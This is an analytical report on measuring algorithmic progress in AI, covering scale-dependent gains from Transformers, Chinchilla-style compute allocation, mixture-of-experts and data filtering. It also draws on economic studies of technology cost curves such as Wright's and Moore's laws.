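The 7.9× is far below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9× by estimates from other research: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The product is 76×, still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×. Even 76× probably overestimates small-scale progress, because it again multiplies gains that researchers measured separately.

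### The gain as a function of compute

The missing progress could lie in gains that grow with scale. With C as the training compute in FLOP, the fitted scaling laws are

$$L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so the gain depends on the loss at which they are compared. At a loss of 5.3, both right-hand sides must equal 3.4. The Transformer then needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the LSTM 8.5 × 10¹⁵, a gain of about 7×. At a loss of 4.4, the Transformer needs 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and the LSTM 8.4 × 10¹⁷, a gain of about 25×. Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9× and 29×. Their figures differ from these because of rounding the exponents to three decimal places, which shows how sensitive the gain is to the exponents.

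The general formula follows from setting the two losses equal. If the Transformer has a budget of C, the LSTM needs G(C) times as much compute, where

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx 9.4 \times 10^{-6}\; C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If C is instead the LSTM's budget, the same steps give a gain of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ × C^0.28, which grows more slowly.

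| Budget | Gain if the Transformer has this budget | Gain if the LSTM has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 15× | 7× |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 37× | 14× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 540× | 90× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,600× | 365× |

The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' figure for training budgets in 2023. An LSTM would have needed 3,600 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with that budget, while a Transformer would have needed 365 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with it. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, the first factor works out to 2.1× a year and the second to 1.7×, though both come from the same two curves. Gundlach and colleagues' published totals fit the first way of counting.

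The formula also puts the LSTM ahead at scales below about 10¹³ FLOP. This may not be true, since that is far below the tested range, but it illustrates how a method with a steeper line can look useless in a small experiment and still help a great deal at full scale.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

A second scale-dependent improvement came from changing how developers divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text, which requires no new kind of network. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at similar rates, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly.

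Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the change was worth without training any models for it. They took the loss formula from the Chinchilla work as correct:

$$L = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} + 1.69$$

They then entered the N and D that Kaplan's rule prescribes for each budget into their formula, and calculated how much less compute would produce the same loss with the best balance of N and D. The gains are as follows.

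| Budget under Kaplan's rule | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 130× |

At around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules nearly agree, so an experiment of that size could not have shown which was better. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a model built by Kaplan's rule would have about 34 trillion parameters and train on only 480 billion tokens, while one built by the Chinchilla formula would have about 330 billion parameters and train on 50 trillion tokens. The 130× gain is therefore measured against a model that no sensible developer would have trained, since the problem would have become obvious long before that scale. The exact values also depend on the constants in the loss formula, and a later reanalysis of DeepMind's data put the irreducible loss at 1.8, not 1.69.

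For a 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues combine the pieces as follows.

| Step | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule | 352× |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used a fixed ratio of text to parameters, close to the one recommended in the Chinchilla paper. The Kaplan step therefore only splits a gain of about 1,300× into two parts, so an error in the 3.7× estimate would not change the total gain. The two scale-dependent steps account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues think better data, better tokenisers, many small untested improvements or an error in their exponents could explain the rest.

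At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, they estimate that algorithms improved by only about 20×. That is 1.3× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.1× a year for the 3,360× improvement. The task, period and methods are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the scale of training. Moore's law would have given 32× over ten years, so someone training very small models may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

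This also affects how to interpret the usual estimate of 3× a year. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula with one rate of progress for models of every size, but the models in their data grew larger over the years. If the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, part of that increase will appear in the estimate as steady progress from new ideas. Epoch AI, where Ho works, accepts that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of changes like the Transformer.

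### One sequence of models, two rates

Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that trains a new model with more compute each year, always using the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer design and the same training method. They ask how fast the company's algorithms are improving.

The gain in algorithmic efficiency over an LSTM is proportional to C^0.39, where C is training compute. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency therefore improves by about 63% a year if compute grows about 3.5× a year, or 87% if compute grows 5×. Measured against dense Transformers, the rate is 0%, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models give the same 2× gain at every scale. Comparison with a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule gives yet another rate.

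Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Someone still using LSTMs would need a multiple of the company's compute to match its latest model, and that multiple would grow by 63% each year. But the company's engineers have found nothing new, and last year's training method would produce this year's model with the same compute. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress is therefore meaningful only if the reference algorithm is specified.

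The choice of reference method matters most when that method is old. Studies that compare new models with methods from 2012 or 2014 count the Transformer's growing advantage as further progress every year, although it comes from a single invention. A study that compared each model with the previous year's best method, at the same compute, would count that advantage only in 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the measured rate against an old method can be fast even when there is no improvement over current models. A fast rate of this kind is therefore poor evidence that new methods are arriving quickly. This is not a forecast that progress will end. The 0% in the example follows from assuming that the company changes nothing, and a real company would probably adopt new methods. Whether progress would slow if compute stopped growing is a separate question, which also depends on what researchers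 have yet to invent.

### How far the extrapolation holds

The largest experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the total of 3,360× applies to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundred thousand times more. Small errors in the exponents become very large errors when extrapolated that far.

The total depends mainly on the gap between the two exponents, which is 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues varied this gap by 25% in each direction. In one version they kept the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, since they had measured models at that scale. In the other they changed only the exponent, which also shifts the curve away from the measured results.

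| Change in the exponent gap | Range of the total gain | Yearly factor, 2012–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| 25% either way, loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed | 485× to 35,860× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| 25% either way, nothing else adjusted | 17× to 2.16 million× | 1.3× to 3.8× |

The middle row is the more reasonable test, because the bottom row includes curves that contradict the experiments. But the middle row's range still contains the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues, so the experiments can't rule out the older total. Gundlach and colleagues have also revised their own total. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference gave it as 6,930×, about twice the figure in their November 2026 version.

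The difference in slope is more certain. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, and the gap between the exponents is 26 times larger. Changing the assumed irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 also changes the exponents relatively little. In the scenarios they tested, the two scale-dependent steps still accounted for most of the progress. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the gain grows with scale for these two networks as they were trained, but the size of the gain in 2023 is a rough guess.

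The way Gundlach and colleagues trained the models may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage, which seriously qualifies the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Among their checks, a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version at every size, and dropout, a technique that older LSTM recipes relied on, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they did not search all the settings at every size, and they acknowledge that better settings could reduce the gap or change the slope. Their LSTM also learned from stretches of 32 tokens, compared with 128 for the Transformer, which may have held it back.

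The Transformer's measured gain depends on which LSTM it is compared with. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. For the same compute, the best xLSTM is larger than the best Transformer and performs better, so the Transformer would show no gain over it. This doesn't undermine the historical comparison, because nobody had an xLSTM in 2012, but it does mean that "compared with LSTMs" isn't a precise description of a reference algorithm.

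Another weakness is that all these models were trained on one dataset, C4, and the exponents in a scaling law can depend on the training text. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers. They note that other researchers found 0.092 to 0.106 in a similar set-up, but Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different text and a different tokeniser. No comparable set of results exists for LSTMs.

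### Do experts help more in larger models?

Gundlach and colleagues did not train mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to set up and measure at small scale. They took their constant 2× figure from other researchers' comparisons and called it provisional. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* had earlier classed both mixture-of-experts models and the Transformer as compute-dependent, and the direct measurements mostly support that classification.

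Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and compared the compute that dense and mixture-of-experts designs needed to reach the same loss. The efficiency gain from using experts grew with compute for every design they tried. From runs with at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted that a design using about 3% of its experts at a time would gain more than 7× at 10²² FLOP. They then tested the prediction on two larger models, both trained on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model, which used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, using about one seventh of the compute.

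Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, predict even larger gains of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP and over 40× beyond 10²⁵. They trained models with up to 3.7 billion parameters, so the second figure is a long extrapolation. The two studies differ more in the size of the gain than in how fast it grows with compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives only about 4.6×. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gain grows by about 26% in their formula and about 15% in the projections from Krajewski and colleagues.

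Under either result, the company in the example that never changes its method would no longer show 0% progress against dense Transformers. If its compute grows 3.5× a year, its measured progress would be about 13% a year using the formula from Tian and colleagues and about 8% using the other, both far below the 63% against LSTMs.

An earlier paper, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend. Across the study's 168 models, experts helped less as models grew. Every model was trained on 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues argue that the result came from fixing both the amount of training text and the size of each expert. When they let both vary, the trend reversed.

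Mixture-of-experts models need more training text than dense models to do their best. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the post in which Gundlach and colleagues presented their work, made this point using graphs from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). By the commenter's reading, using one expert in eight gives a 3× gain and using one in 32 gives 6×, but the best amount of text per active parameter rises by the same factors. A comparison that trains both kinds of model on the amount of text that suits a dense one will therefore underestimate the gain, so the measured effect of scale depends on what the experimenter keeps fixed.

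Some theory still supports a constant gain. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derives worst-case limits on the error of mixture-of-experts models. The exponents are the same as for dense models when size is measured by the parameters used for each token, so adding experts mainly shifts the curve without changing its slope. But Zoubeirou a Mayaki acknowledges that experts may specialise in practice and do better than these limits. The trained models are stronger evidence, and their results point to a gain that grows slowly.

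### Does filtering text help less in larger models?

Other gains may shrink with scale. Developers usually discard most of the web pages they collect and train on the best ones. This saves compute when a model would be trained on only part of the collection anyway. With enough compute, though, developers run out of good pages and have to repeat them, which helps less than training on new text.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) shows the effect in models that learn from images with captions. With the smallest training budget, keeping only the best 10–20% of examples worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With 20 times more training, the order reversed.

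Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of no filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared it with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters than with the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample. Large models even improved when the researchers added documents whose words were in random order.

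The larger the collection, the more compute a model needs before filtering stops helping. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using a filter that keeps 13% of the text. They estimate that for a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, filtering would stop helping near 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current runs, so filtering should still help everyone today. However, the 10³⁰ figure is an extrapolation to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

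If Mohri and colleagues are right, the gain from this filter will fall to 1× at 10³⁰ FLOP, and part of the 12× gain from newer text collections in small training runs may disappear at larger scale. There is little sign of that up to 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which one heavily filtered collection gave a 10× gain, while most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other. They also cite a 2022 study in which a good enough way of choosing examples made the loss fall faster with more data, so the gain would grow with scale. Mohri and colleagues did not test artificial text, which adds good material instead of removing bad, and they expect it could delay the crossing point.

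Nobody has published a measurement of how the gain from post-training varies with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably helps large models more than small ones. A model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and small models seem to level off much earlier. Forethought calls the evidence suggestive at best. An experiment would be difficult because the effect of post-training depends on everything the developer did before it.

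## What do cost records of other technologies show about units and trends?

Economists who study falling prices ran into these problems long before AI researchers did. To measure how fast lighting got cheaper, they must choose whether to track the price of a lamp, a litre of lamp oil or an hour of light, and each choice gives a different rate. They must also decide whether costs fall with time or with the amount people produce, which they can't determine from most of the available data.

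### The price of light

The economist William Nordhaus studied light because it is a service that stayed the same while the products providing it changed. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994), he estimated the price of illumination back to Babylonian times and compared it with a traditional index of lighting prices. He found that the traditional index had overstated the growth in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early 1800s. Over about 190 years, that is an error of less than 4% a year, too small to notice in a single year's figures.

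The two series differ because a traditional index follows the things people buy, such as candles, gas and electricity. The price of light is the price of energy divided by the light that each unit of energy gives. If energy costs the same in two years but lamps get twice as much light out of it, an index of fuel prices doesn't move, while the price of light halves. HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now* lists Nordhaus's estimates of efficiency in lumens per watt. (A lumen is a unit for the amount of light. A candle gives about 13.)

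| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 |

Nordhaus puts the total efficiency gain from 1800 to 1992 at 900-fold, or 3.6% a year, in a passage quoted by the think tank AIER. That gain is enough to explain most of the gap between the two series.

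Price changes are also hard to measure when a new product replaces an old one. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travellers switching from ships to aeroplanes. If a flight costs twice as much as the voyage, it makes little sense to record that the price of the journey has doubled, because flying is faster and more convenient. Statisticians can instead join the two price series so that the switch counts as no change in price, but this leaves out the new product's improvements. Nordhaus could avoid both errors for light by measuring lumens.

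Even with the lumen-hour as the unit, the size of the fall depends on whether the price is measured in money or in hours of work. By Nordhaus's estimates, 1,000 lumen-hours took 5.4 hours of work to buy in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. Part of that 45,000-fold fall comes from higher wages. *Seven centuries of energy services*, by Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, separately estimates that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, while income per person rose 15-fold. Multiplying the fall in price by the rise in income also gives about 45,000. The close match is partly luck, since income per person is not the same as an hourly wage, but it suggests that a 3,000-fold and a 45,000-fold fall can describe the same change in lighting.

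For some products, choosing a unit is easy. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, chose nails because their form and quality have changed little in three centuries, although how they are made has changed completely. Their price fell about 10-fold relative to overall consumer prices from the late 1700s to the mid-twentieth century.

### Computing has no lumen

Computers do a growing number of different tasks. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) defines computer power as the number of times a machine can carry out a given bundle of computations in a given time. Ideally, Nordhaus would have tracked the price of every task computers do, from addition to chess and DNA sequencing, and weighted each by its economic importance. But almost no data exist on how much people used computers for each task or what each was worth to them.

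So he linked several simpler measures: the speed of addition for early calculators, instructions per second for mainframes, and sets of test programs for modern machines. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion from hand calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006.

As a check on the links, a colleague had an ordinary PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper by this test and 410 billion times by the linked index, a difference that hardly matters over such a long period. However, the check covers only arithmetic, which people could already do by hand. Nordhaus points out that an index based on today's tasks would have fallen even faster, because machines of a century ago could not do most of those tasks at any price. The tests of optimisation software had the same problem,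 since the old programs never finished some runs.

Modern benchmarks don't always agree either. Nordhaus compared the yearly improvement in performance per dollar on several of them.

| Computers compared | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The same 30 PCs, 1998–1999 | SYSmark98: 1.46× | WorldBench: 1.27× |
| The same 7 PCs, 1995–1996 | SPEC: 1.95× | WorldBench: 1.94× |
| Different sets of PCs, 1992–2002 | Nordhaus's index: 1.86× | WorldBench: 1.68× |

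The 30 PCs' scores on the first two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96, so both tests ranked the machines almost identically, yet they gave different rates of progress. The organisations behind the tests could not explain this to Nordhaus. The gap could be due to chance, because the period was only 11 months and the standard errors were about as large as the gap. The difference in the last row is more reliable, although part of it may come from the choice of machines. Over ten years, it amounts to a gain of about 490-fold by one measure and 180-fold by the other.

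Coyle and Hampton (2023) provide a clearer case in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, which extends Nordhaus's work to 2022. They used the SPEC benchmarks, which measure both how fast a computer finishes a single task and how many tasks it finishes in a given time. The two improved together until about 2005, when chips became too hot to run much faster and manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead. After that, the speed of single tasks improved more slowly, while the number of tasks completed kept growing at nearly the old rate until about 2015. Whether progress slowed in 2005 therefore depends on whether a user is waiting for one calculation or running thousands.

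The choice between pricing the computation and pricing the machine matters even more. From 1969 to the mid-2000s, the computing a dollar could buy grew about 1.7× a year in Nordhaus's index, while the US government's price index for computers implies about 1.2×. One reason is that the government's statisticians adjusted for components rather than performance. Another is that people were buying more than computing power. In late 2005, the processor in one Dell PC cost $218 and the whole machine cost $809.

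### Sixty-two technologies and six laws

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute collected many such cost records in the Performance Curve Database. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses it to test how well simple formulas predict costs. The data cover 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, for 10 to 39 years each. The researchers included a technology only if its unit kept the same function over the period and they could find both cost and production data for at least ten consecutive years.

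These conditions exclude young technologies, products whose purpose changed, and anything that nobody counts in units of production. The Intelligence Index, the average of AI benchmarks behind Scher's estimates, would fail two of them, because it covers only a few years and its publisher changed the tests several times in 2026. Predicting a fixed collection of text to a fixed loss comes much closer to meeting the condition that the function stay the same. But unlike lumen-hours, a language model's loss is not what customers pay for.

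Even the technologies that passed don't have perfectly constant units. Nagy and colleagues give the example of the transistor. An early stand-alone transistor and one of the many on a modern chip each count as one unit, although they perform very differently. The cost per transistor therefore leaves out improvements in transistor performance.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe the same difficulty in closely related data. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a good unit, but making power stations cleaner and safer raised its cost. A television set is a poor unit because sets improved enormously. Farmer and Lafond write that little data would remain if they dropped every questionable case.

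Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas. In the table, y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is the year, q is that year's production, and x is cumulative production to date. The other letters are constants fitted to each technology.

| Law | Formula | What lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | y = B·e^(−mt) | Time |
| Wright | y = B·x^(−w) | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | y = B·(x − q)^(−w) | Cumulative production up to the year before |
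| Goddard | y = B·q^(−s) | Production in that year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | y = B·q^(−s)·(x − q)^(−w) | Production in that year and before |
| Nordhaus | y = B·e^(−mt)·x^(−w) | Time and cumulative production |

Moore's law originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip, but here it means any exponential fall in cost over time. Wright's law dates from a 1936 study of aircraft by Theodore Wright. The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which a manufacturer gets better at making a product as it makes more units. In Goddard's version, costs fall because of economies of scale instead.

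To compare the laws, Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each formula only to the data from before it, predicted the cost in later years and compared the predictions with what happened. Repeating this for every possible pair of years gave 37,745 errors. They measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between actual and predicted cost, and found that the square root of its size grew roughly in a straight line:

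$$\sqrt{|\text{error}|} \approx a + b \times \text{years ahead}$$

With typical values of a and b, a forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, and the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long ones, probably because its extra constant made it fit noise in the data. The Nordhaus formula, which also has an extra constant, fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

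The technologies differed far more than the laws did.

| | Range across the five remaining laws | Range across technologies, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Initial error, a | 0.16 to 0.19 | −0.10 to +0.17 |
| Growth per year, b | 0.024 to 0.028 | −0.018 to +0.015 |

Both ranges are eight or nine times as wide across technologies as across laws, so when predicting a cost, the technology matters much more than the choice of law.

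That comparison concerns how predictable costs are, but the rates of progress vary widely too. The following rates come from Farmer and Lafond's data.

| Technology | Improvement in cost per year |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 2.3× |
| Hard disk drives | 1.8× |
| Transistors | 1.6× |
| Laser diodes | 1.4× |
| Solar modules | 1.1× |
| Beer (Japan) | 1.03× |
| Milk (US) | 1.02× |

They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The published spread therefore leaves out the cases without progress, as it does with the AI benchmarks.

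### Why Moore's and Wright's laws fit the same data

In 1979 the researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out that if production grows exponentially, Moore's law and Wright's law become the same statement. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at rate m, and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

$$y = B\,e^{-mt}, \qquad x = A\,e^{gt}$$

The second equation gives the time at which production reaches any level x, which is t = ln(x/A)/g. Putting this into the first equation gives

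$$y = B\left(\frac{x}{A}\right)^{-m/g}$$

This is Wright's law with the exponent w = m/g. Cost falls as a power of cumulative production whether or not production causes the fall.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) reports that the price of solar modules fell at a rate of 0.121 a year over 41 years, while cumulative production grew at 0.318 a year. The identity predicts a Wright exponent of 0.121/0.318 = 0.38, and the measured value is 0.380. The price fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production (Wright's law), or by 11% a year (Moore's law). The data fit both descriptions equally well, because cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years and a fall of 11% a year also comes to 23% over 2.2 years.

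The identity holds for most of the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied, but not for all of them.

| Technology | Fall in cost, m | Growth of cumulative production, g | m/g | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
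| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In the last two rows, production grew very unevenly. Lafond and colleagues estimate the exponent from yearly changes, so a sudden jump in production without a matching fall in cost lowers the estimate. Technologies like these could help researchers distinguish between the two laws, but the data contain few of them.

They are rare partly because of simple arithmetic. Cumulative production adds up every past year, so one unusual year changes it little. Lafond and colleagues show that if yearly production grows at rate g with random fluctuations of size σ_q, the fluctuations in the growth of cumulative production have a size of about

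$$\sigma_x \approx \sigma_q \sqrt{\tanh(g/2)}$$

When production grows by 10% a year, fluctuations in the growth of cumulative production are only about a fifth as large as those in the growth of production itself. For beer, the yearly growth of production varied by about 9 percentage points, and that of cumulative production by only 1.6. Cumulative production is therefore so smooth that it is almost indistinguishable from a steady trend over time.

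### Attempts to separate time from production

Nordhaus saw this as a serious problem for models of climate policy, many of which assume that producing more of a technology makes it cheaper. He set out his objections in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014). The central one follows from the same algebra. Suppose that cost would fall at rate h even without any production, and that production lowers it further with a true exponent w. The total rate of decline is then m = h + wg. A researcher who fits Wright's law alone will attribute the whole fall to production and estimate

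$$\frac{m}{g} = w + \frac{h}{g}$$

which is too high by h/g. If half of the fall in solar prices had come from progress unrelated to production, the true exponent would be 0.19 instead of 0.38, and doubling cumulative production would cut the price by 12%, not 23%. A government that paid for extra solar panels to bring down their price would get much less than it expected.

Falling costs can also increase production, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Costs would then fall as production rose even if manufacturers learned nothing from producing more.

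The Nordhaus formula, which includes both time and production, predicted very badly in the hindcasts. Time and production move together so closely that small chance variations in the data determine how much of the fall in cost is attributed to each.

Lafond and colleagues also compared the two laws, using year-to-year changes instead of long-run levels. They fitted each law to five yearly changes at a time and forecast the years that followed. The errors of the two laws were usually similar in size and direction. Wright's law was only slightly better, even though they gave it the true future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Their derivation shows that Wright's law should forecast clearly better only if past production grew at very uneven rates, which it rarely did.

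Other researchers have reached more definite but opposite conclusions. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth that found Wright's law vastly superior to a time trend. They also cite 2016 work by Magee and colleagues, who measured experience by patents per year. In fields where that number did not grow exponentially, costs still fell exponentially, which favours a time trend over Wright's law.

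A better test needs production to change for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found one in American military production in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down? World War II as a Natural Experiment*. The armed forces ordered aircraft and ships to fight the war, not because prices had fallen, and orders rose and fell with the war instead of growing smoothly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute the fall in costs about equally to accumulated experience and to a trend over time.

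This is the strongest evidence of its kind, and it contradicts both laws in their pure form. How far it applies in peacetime is less clear, because a war changes many other things, including how hard firms look for improvements, and this could speed up the trend over time.

The difference between the laws matters little in practice as long as production keeps growing as before. One can use the figures for solar modules to calculate how much the price would fall over ten years under each law and under an equal mixture of the two.

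| Production over the next ten years | Moore's law | Half of each | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production keeps growing at 0.318 a year | 3.4× | 3.4× | 3.4× |
| Its growth rate doubles | 3.4× | 6.1× | 11× |
| Yearly production stops growing | 3.4× | 2.4× | 1.7× |

All three columns fit the past data equally well, but in the second and third rows their predictions for the future differ by a factor of two or more. The same ambiguity arises in AI, where training compute has grown roughly exponentially while methods improved.

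Nagy and colleagues expect that Moore's law may give worse forecasts over longer periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over many decades. They can't confirm this with their database, which contains too few technologies whose production departed from steady exponential growth.

### How far ahead a trend is useful

Farmer and Lafond took Moore's law as a working assumption and asked how large its forecast errors should be. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so cost doesn't return to its old trend line after a bad year.

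If a forecaster estimates the average from n past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

$$K^2 \cdot \frac{n-1}{n-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{n}\right)$$

where K is the estimated size of the yearly shocks. The term τ comes from future shocks, which add up. The term τ²/n comes from error in the estimated trend, which grows the further anyone extends the line. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K too.

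For solar modules, K is about 0.15. A ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of 3.2 if it were based on five past changes, and by a factor of 1.8 if it were based on 30. Taking measurements more often would barely improve the estimated trend, because its accuracy depends on how many years the data cover. This is a problem for the studies of AI benchmarks that cover only one to three years.

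Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making thousands of forecasts of past costs for their 53 technologies. After they allowed for one year's shock tending to carry over into the next, the errors for all the technologies followed a single distribution. This let them attach probabilities to a forecast. For example, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013.

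They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. The size of the shocks, K, is about 0.02 + 0.76r, where r is the rate at which the logarithm of cost falls each year. They know of no reason to have expected this relationship, but it fits their data well.

The usual figure for AI, an improvement of 3× a year, corresponds to an r of 1.1, somewhat above the fastest technology in their data. If the relation extended that far, K would be about 0.86. About one year in six would have a gain of less than 1.3×, and another one in six a gain of more than 7×, even with no change in the underlying trend. It is uncertain whether algorithmic progress in AI behaves like the cost of hard disks or DNA sequencing, but if it does, two careful studies of different short periods could easily disagree several-fold about the same task.

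## Does AI's algorithmic progress follow the calendar or the growth of compute?

Most estimates treat algorithmic progress as a function of the date. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, for example, all models published in the same year benefit equally from better methods. But training compute grew exponentially over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7× to 4.6×). It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether progress follows the date or compute, the same difficulty that Sahal described for Moore's and Wright's laws. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, rather than time, may explain most of the progress.

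### One record, two readings

Suppose that algorithms become 3× more efficient each year while compute grows 4.1×. Compute then takes 1.63 years to grow tenfold, and in that time efficiency rises by a factor of 3^1.63, or about 6. A gain of 3× a year and a gain of 6× for every tenfold rise in compute therefore describe the past equally well, but their predictions differ greatly if the growth rate of training compute changes.

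| Growth of training runs over the next five years | Algorithmic gain if progress follows the calendar | Gain if it follows compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× a year, as before | 243× | 243× |
| 2× a year | 243× | 15× |
| None | 243× | 1× |

If training runs stop growing, progress that follows the calendar would still cut the compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today to about 4 × 10²² FLOP in five years. Progress that follows the growth of compute would stop, so matching that model would still take 10²⁵ FLOP.

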